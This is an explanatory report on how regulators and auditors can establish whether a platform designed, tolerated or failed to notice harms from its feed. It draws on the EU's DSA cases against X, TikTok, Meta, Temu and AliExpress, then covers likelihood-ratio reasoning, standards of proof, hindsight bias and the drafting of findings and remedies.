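The Commission called the delay intentional. Somebody set the figure of 100 by hand, but the Commission did not identify that person or obtain an explanation from them. An engineer could have meant 100 requests as a generous upper limit and turned it into a fixed wait by mistake. That would explain how the delay began, but not why engineers who were monitoring it left it in place.

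Software was also supposed to be able to query the archive automatically, but for months it could not. X blamed a bug and said it had fixed it on 13 July 2024, as soon as it identified the cause. The Commission had issued its preliminary findings the day before. CheckFirst, a research company, had reported the fault to X in writing on 8 November 2023. If anyone responsible read the report, X knew about the fault for eight months before fixing it.

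### "Could not have been unaware"

To impose a fine, the European Commission had to show that X had acted intentionally or negligently. In recitals 601 to 607, it concluded that X "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rules, using almost the same words as the Court of Justice in *Deutsche Wohnen*. In its brief reasons, it considered the obligations clear, noted that X consisted of large companies that could take legal advice, and found that X had adopted each disputed measure consciously.

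X argued in its defence that the law was new and vague. No court had interpreted the three articles, the Commission had issued no guidelines on them, and X said it had always acted in good faith. It also argued that the DSA's novelty should rule out a fine even if X had been at fault. The Commission answered that companies must study a new law carefully and comply from the moment it applies, and that having to issue guidelines first would prevent it from enforcing the DSA for a substantial period. It accepted novelty only as a reason to reduce the fine.

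This defence is stronger for the advertisement archive than for the use of "verified". The word clearly suggests verification, even without guidelines, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about which search criteria an archive must offer. The Commission's preliminary view was that users should be able to search for paid promotions in ordinary posts, but it dropped that objection after accepting that the law did not require this.

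X also pointed out that its 2024 audit had reached a positive conclusion on the archive. The Commission replied that audits inform its work but don't bind it. It added that, according to the same report, the auditors couldn't get automated access to work and found the search results too difficult for an average user. A favourable conclusion does little to protect a company if the auditor's own notes contradict it.

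In its final assessment, the Commission concluded that X had infringed the rules "intentionally or, at the very least, negligently", without deciding which. In recital 609, which summarises its preliminary findings, it went further, saying that X "intentionally maintained" the badge's old design "so as to deceive" users. The Commission did not repeat the phrase "so as to deceive" in its final assessment, and it found no aggravating circumstances.

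Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission did not legally need to find intent, and doing so would have given X another point to attack in court. The decision is therefore poor evidence that a regulator has found X guilty of deceiving people on purpose.

The checkmark case is also only a limited guide to recommender systems, because no model had learned the practices at issue. X's staff chose the badge, its wording and the delay, and the only piece of ranking that the Commission criticised was a hand-set rule that moved paying subscribers' replies higher. If a company writes the word "verified" itself, it is easy to conclude that it could not have been unaware of what the badge implied. It would be much harder to conclude the same about a correlation between low moods and viewing time that a model had learned by itself.

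In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) observes that the Commission regarded the breaches as self-explanatory. It relied on X's answers, outside studies, interviews and its own tests. Researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached most of the same results. Fabbri suggests that proving a feed addictive may require investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X. The Commission left X's handling of risks to elections and public debate to a separate case.

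In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, alleging a superficial investigation and procedural errors. A judgment could clarify how much evidence an authority needs to say that a company "could not have been unaware" when the authority has not named anyone who knew.

### The objections of House Republicans

The House Republicans who released the decision called its reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship". In *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, Jackson and Szóka (2026) compare the Republicans' criticisms with the text of the decision and reject nearly all of them.

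The Republicans mocked the Commission for using a Donald Duck account with a checkmark as an example, since nobody would take it for a real duck. That is a fair criticism of the example, and the Commission itself concedes that some invented accounts are obvious. But the Commission's case doesn't depend on that example, because it also describes a traveller who complained about a missing refund to what looked like a travel company's verified account, whose operator then tried to defraud the traveller.

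Another objection is that the EU was claiming power over American data. The relevant page is partly blacked out, so outsiders can't fully settle the point. According to Jackson and Szóka, however, X was fined for turning away American researchers who wanted to study risks in the EU.

The Republicans also said that the Commission had punished X for supplying advertising data in a spreadsheet. The Commission did object to the spreadsheets, but it had more serious complaints about the archive. One file held at least 161 million entries, because each entry appeared at least 57 times, and it was too large for ordinary software to open. Only 58 per cent of a sample of 250 advertisements shown to French users appeared in the archive.

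The charge of censorship is the least convincing, because none of the three breaches concerns what people may post. X's complaint that the investigation was partial has a little more support. Early on, the German regulator told the Commission that X's explanations of the badge were transparent and freely accessible. The Commission looked into this and had good reasons to disagree, but it would have been fairer to discuss the German view in its preliminary findings, which did not mention it.

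### Temu and AliExpress

In 2026 the Commission imposed larger fines on two online marketplaces, €200 million on Temu and €550 million on AliExpress. Both cases concerned how the companies had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products reaching their customers, rather than manipulation. They still show how the Commission applies Articles 34 and 35, the rules most likely to cover the teenager's feed.

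In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's risk assessment was inadequate because it relied on general information about the industry instead of specific facts about Temu's own marketplace. In a test purchase exercise, shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. Temu could have run the same test. The Commission did not have to show that anyone at Temu wanted to sell unsafe toys, or even knew about a particular one.

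The preliminary findings against AliExpress, from June 2025, focused more on safeguards that existed but worked badly. For example, the company had a policy of penalising traders who repeatedly offered illegal goods, but it did not enforce the policy properly. An auditor of the teenager's feed could look for the same weakness, such as a written limit on sad videos that rarely takes effect.

Together the two fines are more than six times as large as X's. Fines also depend on things like turnover and how long the breach lasted, so the marketplaces weren't necessarily more to blame. But companies can't expect a small fine just because nobody accuses them of bad intentions.

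### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission has begun to apply the same two articles to feeds. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, including that of minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

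The Commission has accused TikTok of carelessness but has not alleged that it wanted to make anyone ill. Figures on night-time use would still be important evidence of fault, because they are in the company's own logs. TikTok could answer that a teenager who watches at midnight isn't necessarily addicted, and the auditor would then ask whether TikTok had ever tried to distinguish addicted teenagers from others who watch that late.

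TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said that it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that come much closer to the teenager's case. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In a longer statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission explains that the system treats watching and liking such videos as "positive signs of interest". This loop filled the teenager's feed, and it can operate without a rule about sad videos or anyone wanting to show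 them.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists EU regulators had never directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system before the TikTok case. The regulators deliberately chose legal videos that TikTok's own rules allowed, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. Such videos may be harmless individually, so the alleged harm comes from repetition.

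The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It has not explained its test methods, because it fears that platforms would learn to cheat. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

That may be true for proving a breach of Articles 34 and 35, because test accounts can reveal a lot about the risk. But the Commission also wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of on signals such as viewing time. To justify that remedy, it needs to know that viewing time is responsible. TikTok's past experiments could show this, as could rerunning the ranking with a lower weight on viewing time. The Commission's methods are also secret, so outsiders don't know what it compared the 20,000 videos with.

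The best public evidence of what TikTok knew is its own 2025 risk assessment report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines this report, in which TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content". TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even if every video is allowed on the platform. It rates the broad category containing this risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

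Isola found little evidence for the lower rating. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the feed from showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. But TikTok supports its rating by citing the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that stay up, so the removals are no evidence of whether it works. TikTok also reports how many people use its other tools, but not whether their feeds change. The Commission believes that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

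If that is right, the harm was no longer emergent by the time TikTok wrote its 2025 report. Whether TikTok tolerated it depends on what it knew about its safeguards. A company that wrongly believes its safeguard works may be negligent, but it has not knowingly let the harm continue. If TikTok had seen dispersion fail in its own tests and carried on, it would have tolerated the harm. The results of those tests are therefore likely to be the most important documents in the case.

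Such results may exist. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users. This group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. Withholding a new feature from a control group is also a normal way to test it, and isn't evidence that anyone wanted those users harmed. But TikTok should have been able to compare users with and without the safeguard. If the comparison showed early on that the safeguard helped, TikTok would need a good reason for every further month it left the control group without it.

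The Commission has not publicly alleged intent in this case either. An official did say the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement, which sounds like a criticism of TikTok's aims. But as with Facebook's ranking weights, a company can aim for engagement without intending to show unhappy teenagers more sad videos.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* (2026). The company also faces preliminary findings from July 2026 on the protection of minors' accounts.

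The proposed KIDS Act might let regulators prove future cases with much less evidence. It would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials said their investigation of TikTok directly inspired this rule. A regulator could then prove a breach from the list of signals a feed uses, without showing that the feed harmed anyone or that the company knew.

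### Facebook and Instagram

In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Since May 2024 it had been investigating whether the two services, including their algorithms, might encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into rabbit holes. The concerns it published at the start were about risk and inadequate safeguards, and it did not accuse Meta of intending harm. Meta replied at the time that it had spent a decade developing more than 50 tools and policies to protect young people.

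The important questions are whether each tool changes what young people see or how long they stay, and whether Meta checked. TikTok's case shows that the number of tools is not very informative. The Commission may have an advantage that it lacked against X. American lawsuits have already made many of Meta's internal documents public, including material on Project Mercury, and the Commission can demand the rest of the files that lawyers quoted from. Evidence that Meta had a warning in 2020 would help prove fault, but it would not by itself prove that Meta's safeguards were inadequate in 2026, since the services have changed.

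### The French criminal inquiry into X

The Commission did not have to decide whether X acted intentionally, but a French criminal court probably would. In January 2025 Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained to prosecutors in Paris that X had changed its algorithm in ways that biased what users saw. In July 2025 the prosecutors asked the police to investigate X and people acting for it on suspicion of distorting the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

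The inquiry later grew to include Grok, X's chatbot. Jackson and Szóka link the February 2026 search of X's Paris office to sexualised images that people had made with Grok without the consent of those shown. Investigating judges have led the inquiry since May 2026 and must look for evidence both for and against the suspects. They can order expert examinations, and at the end they decide whether anyone should stand trial. These steps do not establish that X manipulated its algorithm.

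French legislators created the offence of distorting a data-processing system in 1988, mainly with hackers in mind. It carries up to five years in prison, or more for an organised group. Under the French Penal Code, offences of this seriousness require intent unless the law provides otherwise, so prosecutors would have to prove that somebody knowingly distorted the system. They would not have to prove a motive, because French criminal law separates motive from intent. An engineer who knowingly rigged the ranking to please his boss would have the required intent even if he had no interest in politics.

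Convicting the company itself would be harder still, because under French law a company is criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. The Commission can fine a company without identifying a guilty individual, but French prosecutors would probably have to connect the distortion to someone with the authority to represent X.

So an effect that emerged unnoticed from training could not lead to a conviction for this offence. A tolerated effect might not either, because the law punishes people who distort a system, and it is doubtful that leaving a learned bias alone would count. The offence most naturally covers a designed effect, but X could argue that it owns the system and decides how the feed should rank posts, so any change became the new normal operation.

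To answer this, prosecutors would need to know how the feed was supposed to work, for example from what X had told its users or regulators. They would have a fairly strong case if a secret rule boosted Musk's posts, contrary to X's published description of its ranking, but a very weak one if a model had learned to favour conservative activists because people engaged with them.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, if either did. Outside researchers have found that X's feed leans right and that Musk's reach rose suddenly in July 2024, but they couldn't determine why.

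X denies manipulating its algorithm and calls the inquiry politically motivated. In July 2025 it refused to give the authorities its recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts. It said they planned to use hostile experts, one of whom had campaigned for people to leave X. X is entitled to worry, but an expert's opinions matter less if someone else can repeat the tests. X weakened its case for secrecy by publishing its ranking weights in August 2026.

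The judges, however, need the versions that were running before the January 2025 complaint, and records of who changed them and on whose instructions. If X has not kept those versions, the judges will have to assess intent mainly from messages and what its engineers are willing to say.

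## Weighing the evidence and writing the finding

By the end of an investigation, the auditor of the teenager's feed may have results from test accounts, reruns of the ranking and internal documents. Usually no single item establishes whether the company designed the harm, tolerated it or never noticed it. The auditor can combine the items by asking how much more likely each would be under one finding than under another.

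### The likelihood ratio

The answer to that question is a number called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if finding A is true) ÷ P(evidence, if finding B is true)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither A nor B. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of A against B by ten, whatever they were before.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) recommends this method for evaluative reports in every forensic discipline. According to slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, the expert should assess the value of the findings and not give an opinion on the competing explanations. An engineer who has rerun the ranking should therefore report how well the result fits each explanation and leave the regulator, who has also read the emails, to decide which is true.

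These probabilities are easy to reverse by mistake. Even if 60 per cent of companies that tolerate a harm leave a record of rejecting a remedy, it doesn't follow that 60 per cent of companies with such a record tolerated the harm.

| Evidence | Findings it separates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts or donated feeds contain the harmful pattern | None | The videos would be the same in all three cases |
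| The pattern vanishes when the objective changes | Designed by a hand-set rule, from emergent | A rule would usually go on working under a new objective |
| A memo proposes using low moods to lengthen sessions | Designed, from tolerated | A company that merely puts up with an effect has no reason to plan it |
| Managers received a test result that revealed the harm | Tolerated, from emergent | They can't have been unaware of the effect after reading it |
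| Managers rejected a remedy that had worked in a test | Tolerated, from emergent | They knew of the effect and could have reduced it |
| Regular, competent tests for this harm found nothing | Emergent without fault, from emergent through negligence | The company took care |

Behavioural evidence is still essential, because without it there may be no harm to explain.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often companies design or tolerate such effects.

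Suppose the auditor initially gives a probability of 0.6 that the sad videos are emergent, 0.3 that they are tolerated and 0.1 that they are designed. The auditor then learns that the effect disappears when the objective changes, and that managers rejected a fix after an internal warning.

| | Designed | Tolerated | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the effect vanishes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
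| Probability of a rejected remedy after a warning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Product of the three | 0.0100 | 0.1440 | 0.0096 |
| Product ÷ sum of the products (0.1636) | 6% | 88% | 6% |

The technical result alone would have left the probabilities at 3, 32 and 65 per cent. That result counts against a hand-set rule, but it is equally likely whether the company tolerated the effect or never noticed it. The rejected remedy changes the conclusion because it is thirty times as likely if the company tolerated the effect as if it never noticed it (0.6 ÷ 0.02). The 0.02 allows for the possibility that the record is misleading, for example because the remedy concerned a different problem or the warning never reached the managers who rejected the remedy.

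These percentages apply only from the date managers rejected the remedy. If they rejected it in September, that decision is weak evidence of what the company knew in the spring, and "emergent" is still the most likely finding for that earlier period.

The company will probably object to the starting probabilities, especially if the auditor based them on how other companies behave. The auditor can answer by varying them:

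| Starting probabilities (designed, tolerated, emergent) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6%, 88%, 6% |
| 0.02, 0.08, 0.9 (trusting) | 4%, 70%, 26% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (suspicious) | 17%, 82%, 1% |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (very suspicious) | 42%, 57%, 1% |

"Tolerated" remains the most probable explanation unless, before seeing the evidence, a reader considered "emergent" more than 30 times as probable as "tolerated", or "designed" nearly five times as probable. Publishing these two thresholds is better than defending one set of starting probabilities, because readers can then check whether their own exceed either threshold.

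The weakest number in the example is the 0.2. It is based on the assumption that a company that wanted the harm would probably have written a rule. But staff could have chosen viewing time as the objective because it exploits low moods, in which case the effect would disappear if the objective were removed. If companies usually worked that way, the right figure might be 0.8, which would raise the probability of "designed" from 6 to 21 per cent. Only evidence of why staff chose the objective would settle this.

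### When two pieces of evidence are really one

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we assume a particular finding is true. For example, if the company did tolerate the harm, learning that the effect vanished shouldn't change the probability that the company rejected a remedy.

Internal documents often break this assumption because people copy from each other. Suppose the auditor also finds a chat message about the rejected remedy and gives it the same probabilities as the launch review (0.5, 0.6 and 0.02). The probability of "tolerated" rises to 94 per cent and that of "emergent" falls to 0.2 per cent. But if the writer of the message knew about the remedy only from the launch review, the message adds no evidence, and the probabilities should stay at 88 per cent for "tolerated" and 6 per cent for "emergent".

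The technical and documentary evidence can also overlap. The remedy that managers rejected may have been the change of objective. If so, a company that had designed the harm through its objective would be especially likely to have both an effect that vanishes when the objective changes and a remedy to reject. Raising the 0.5 to 0.9 to allow for this increases the probability of "designed" from 6 to about 10 per cent.

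To avoid counting the same evidence twice, auditors can trace each item to its origin, such as an experiment, witness or database, and assign a single set of probabilities to all items with the same origin. Ten emails about one test are one piece of evidence about the harm, though they may help to prove who knew of it.

### How sure the decision-maker has to be

In a common-law civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some issues require stronger proof, such as punitive damages in California, which require "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt or, in France, the judges' firm inner conviction. Courts rarely attach percentages to these phrases.

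Regulators' fines fall somewhere in between, and EU courts have been strict about them in competition cases. According to the law firm De Bandt, the General Court held in 2022 that the Commission must prove an infringement with precise and consistent evidence that leaves no residual doubt. The case concerned a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel for its rebates to customers. The court annulled the decision in part because the Commission's analysis was incomplete (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine*, 2022). Competition Policy International (2019) quotes earlier case law that gives a company the benefit of any doubt when it faces a fine. These principles probably also apply to fines under the DSA, since they rest on the presumption of innocence.

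*The Elusive Standard of Proof in EU Competition Cases* argues that EU courts don't really reason from a fixed standard, even though *no residual doubt* sounds close to the criminal one. The courts seem closer to the civil-law tradition, in which the question is whether the evidence convinces the judge.

The legal element to be proved matters as much as the standard of proof. In the example, no single finding is more than 88 per cent probable, but a fine under the DSA requires only intention or negligence, so "designed" and "tolerated" both count, and together they come to 94 per cent. If the company carelessly failed to check in half of the remaining 6 per cent of cases, the probability of at least negligence is 97 per cent. For a criminal offence that requires someone to have wanted the harm, only the 6 per cent for "designed" counts. The same file could therefore support a fine and a civil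 claim but fall far short of supporting a conviction.

A high probability that the manipulation was designed or tolerated doesn't rule out a specific innocent explanation. If the company argues that the rejected remedy concerned a different group of users, the auditor has to check the test records, no matter how low the estimated probability of "emergent" has become.

### The cost of being wrong

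Calling an emergent effect "tolerated" punishes a company for something it didn't know, and other companies learn that it is dangerous to have a warning in their files. Calling a tolerated effect "emergent" leaves in place the managers who ignored the warning and the procedures that allowed them to. Calling a tolerated effect "designed" gives the company an easy point to attack on appeal and can lead to an order against an aim that nobody had.

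One can use these costs to decide how sure to be before acting:

minimum probability = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)

Suppose, again for illustration, that a temporary limit on sad videos would waste €1 million if it proved unnecessary, while leaving it out would cause €4 million of harm if it was needed. A regulator should impose the limit once the harm is more than 20 per cent probable (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). If it considers an undeserved fine nine times as bad as a missed one, it should wait for a probability of 90 per cent before imposing a fine. The DSA allows for this difference, since in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of a breach, well before it could justify a fine.

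### When the company refuses to produce evidence

A company's refusal to release its test results is evidence that it knew of a harm only to the extent that companies that knew are more likely to refuse. Suppose 60 per cent of companies that knew would refuse, and 30 per cent of those that didn't know would also refuse because they worry about trade secrets, privacy or hostile experts. The likelihood ratio is then 2. In the worked example, leaving out the evidence of the rejected remedy, a refusal would raise the probability that the company knew from 35 to 52 per cent, which is a reason to keep investigating but a poor basis for a fine.

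Missing records support a much stronger inference against a company if it had clear notice to keep them, had no lawful reason to withhold them, and lost those from exactly the months in dispute. When electronic messages are lost, American federal courts generally allow this inference only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the messages. In EU competition cases, companies must hand over existing documents but needn't give answers that admit a breach, so an auditor shouldn't treat a refusal to give such answers as evidence against them.

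A company that stays silent can still lose its defence. According to Ganado Advocates' account of the Intel case, a company has to offer a plausible alternative once the Commission has evidence that appears to allow only an unlawful explanation. A platform that keeps its launch reviews secret will find that difficult. Even then, refusing to disclose them helps mainly to show that the company knew something, and is weak evidence that anyone wanted the harm.

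### Judging a decision after the harm has happened

The people weighing the evidence already know that the harm occurred, which makes it look more foreseeable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this on 76 students in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was worth taking under Learned Hand's cost formula if the yearly risk of a flood was above 10 per cent.

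Of the students who considered the question before any flood, 24 per cent would have hired the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence in a mock trial after a flood, and 58 per cent of them held the city liable for not hiring one. When the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, the figure was still 56 per cent. Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with 84 German judges, in which those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

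A better remedy is to state what the risk was at the time. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, described a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. Participants judged her more negligent if a flood then killed people. When an expert witness put the original risk at 5 per cent, the outcome no longer significantly affected judgments of negligence, although more than half of participants still rated the risk above 5 per cent. Participants still blamed her more after a flood, but the gap was about half as large as it was without the expert's estimate.

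For the teenager's feed, the auditor could give an outside expert only the documents that existed on the day of the launch review and ask how likely the harm looked. The expert shouldn't know what happened to any user afterwards.

*Hindsight Evidence* fairly objects that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions. If 2,000 teenagers became ill, the risk was probably not tiny. The illnesses are evidence of how large the risk was, but the auditor still has to show what the company could have known about it.

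### Bad side effects look intentional

A similar problem makes a tolerated harm look designed when people judge intent. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. He knows it will raise profits and harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all about the environment. Eighty-two per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and he cared just as little, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

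Knobe found the same pattern with a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. 77 per cent of people called the effect intentional if the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, but only 30 per cent did if it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people assigned much more blame for the bad effects than praise for the good ones (4.8 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6).

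These were small samples, but the result has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a somewhat larger effect than the original, 1.75 standard deviations against 1.45, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional while 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. The gap was even wider among managers. At least one study, the Iranian *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, did not find the effect across its more varied scenarios.

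Judges also seem readier to call a harm intentional than a help. In Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, 86 per cent of 36 French judges called the harm intentional and 11 per cent the help. A second group of 32 judges read about a mayor who ignored the environmental cost of a new road. They rated the harm as more intentional when animals died than when the road disturbed them only temporarily (5.2 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale). This second result is less secure, because Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* found limited and inconsistent effects of severity. It did find that both lay people and legal professionals judged a director of bad character to have acted more intentionally, so an auditor who already dislikes a platform's owner should consider whether that dislike is influencing the finding.

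Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is an error, because the ordinary word "intentionally" may include a moral judgment. An auditor can avoid the dispute by saying instead that the chairman tolerated the harm. An auditor can also check a finding of design by imagining that the side effect had been good. If rewarding viewing time had made lonely teenagers more cheerful, and managers had known and not cared, few people would say that the company had designed its feed to cheer them up, so the same evidence shouldn't be enough to prove that it designed the feed to make them sad.

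### What to write down

A written finding needs a precise claim, the period it covers, the evidence, the alternatives the auditor has excluded and the degree of confidence. For the teenager's feed, using the invented results from earlier, it might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company tolerated a pattern in which its main feed showed fifteen-year-olds more sad videos after they had finished several in one evening |
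| Period | September to December. The pattern began in January, a researcher reported it in June, and engineers tested a limit in July |
| Evidence | Sad videos dominated 12 per cent of the test accounts that lingered on them and 4 per cent of the controls. The gap vanished in a rerun without viewing time. The limit cut exposure by 60 per cent and viewing time by 0.4 per cent. The feed's director saw these results and rejected the limit to meet a target |
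| Alternatives excluded | Users' own searches, because the test accounts made none. A hand-set rule, because the code contained none and the gap vanished. A protective reason for rejecting the limit, because neither the launch review nor the director mentioned one |
| Confidence | High that the director knew from September. Low that anyone wanted the harm. A record that staff kept the objective because low moods lengthen sessions would change the finding to "designed" |

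Whether the company was negligent between January and June is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Keeping claims separate also helps the others survive if one fails on appeal. The European Commission based its decision against X on separate provisions for the breach, the order to end it and the fine, so a court could in principle reject the fine and uphold the rest.

Confidence is the hardest part of a finding to express. Most experts in forensic statistics favour likelihood ratios, but *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) concludes that existing research doesn't establish how to present them so that lay people understand. It seems sensible to state the conclusion in words and put the calculation in an annex, with every assumed number marked as such.

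### Fitting the remedy to the finding

If the company designed the harm, the order should end the practice immediately and forbid substitutes. For a while, the regulator should also see new versions of the feed before they launch.

For a tolerated harm, the company often has a remedy in its files, so the order can be specific. It might require the July limit within 30 days and a fall in exposure of at least 50 per cent within 90, which is smaller than the fall the company's own test achieved. The Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. By comparison, eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X got 60 working days to explain how it would fix its checkmarks and 90 to submit an action plan on the other breaches.

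If a harm is emergent, the platform needs a different objective, such as one that gives less weight to viewing time and more to what users say they want. It then has to monitor for more than sad videos, because the new objective may cause another unexpected harm.

If two findings remain plausible, the regulator should look for an order that works under both. In the worked example, the regulator would impose the limit with a deadline and also ban the use of signs of low mood to lengthen sessions, since this ban would barely affect an honest company.

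The regulator can then use the test accounts to check whether the order has worked, but it will need more of them than it took to discover the problem. With 200 accounts in each group and 4 per cent of feeds dominated by sad videos in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a remaining gap of 3 points. With 2,000 accounts in each group, the margin is about 1.2 points. The regulator should repeat the test after every major retraining, since a model that keeps learning from the same users can relearn the pattern.
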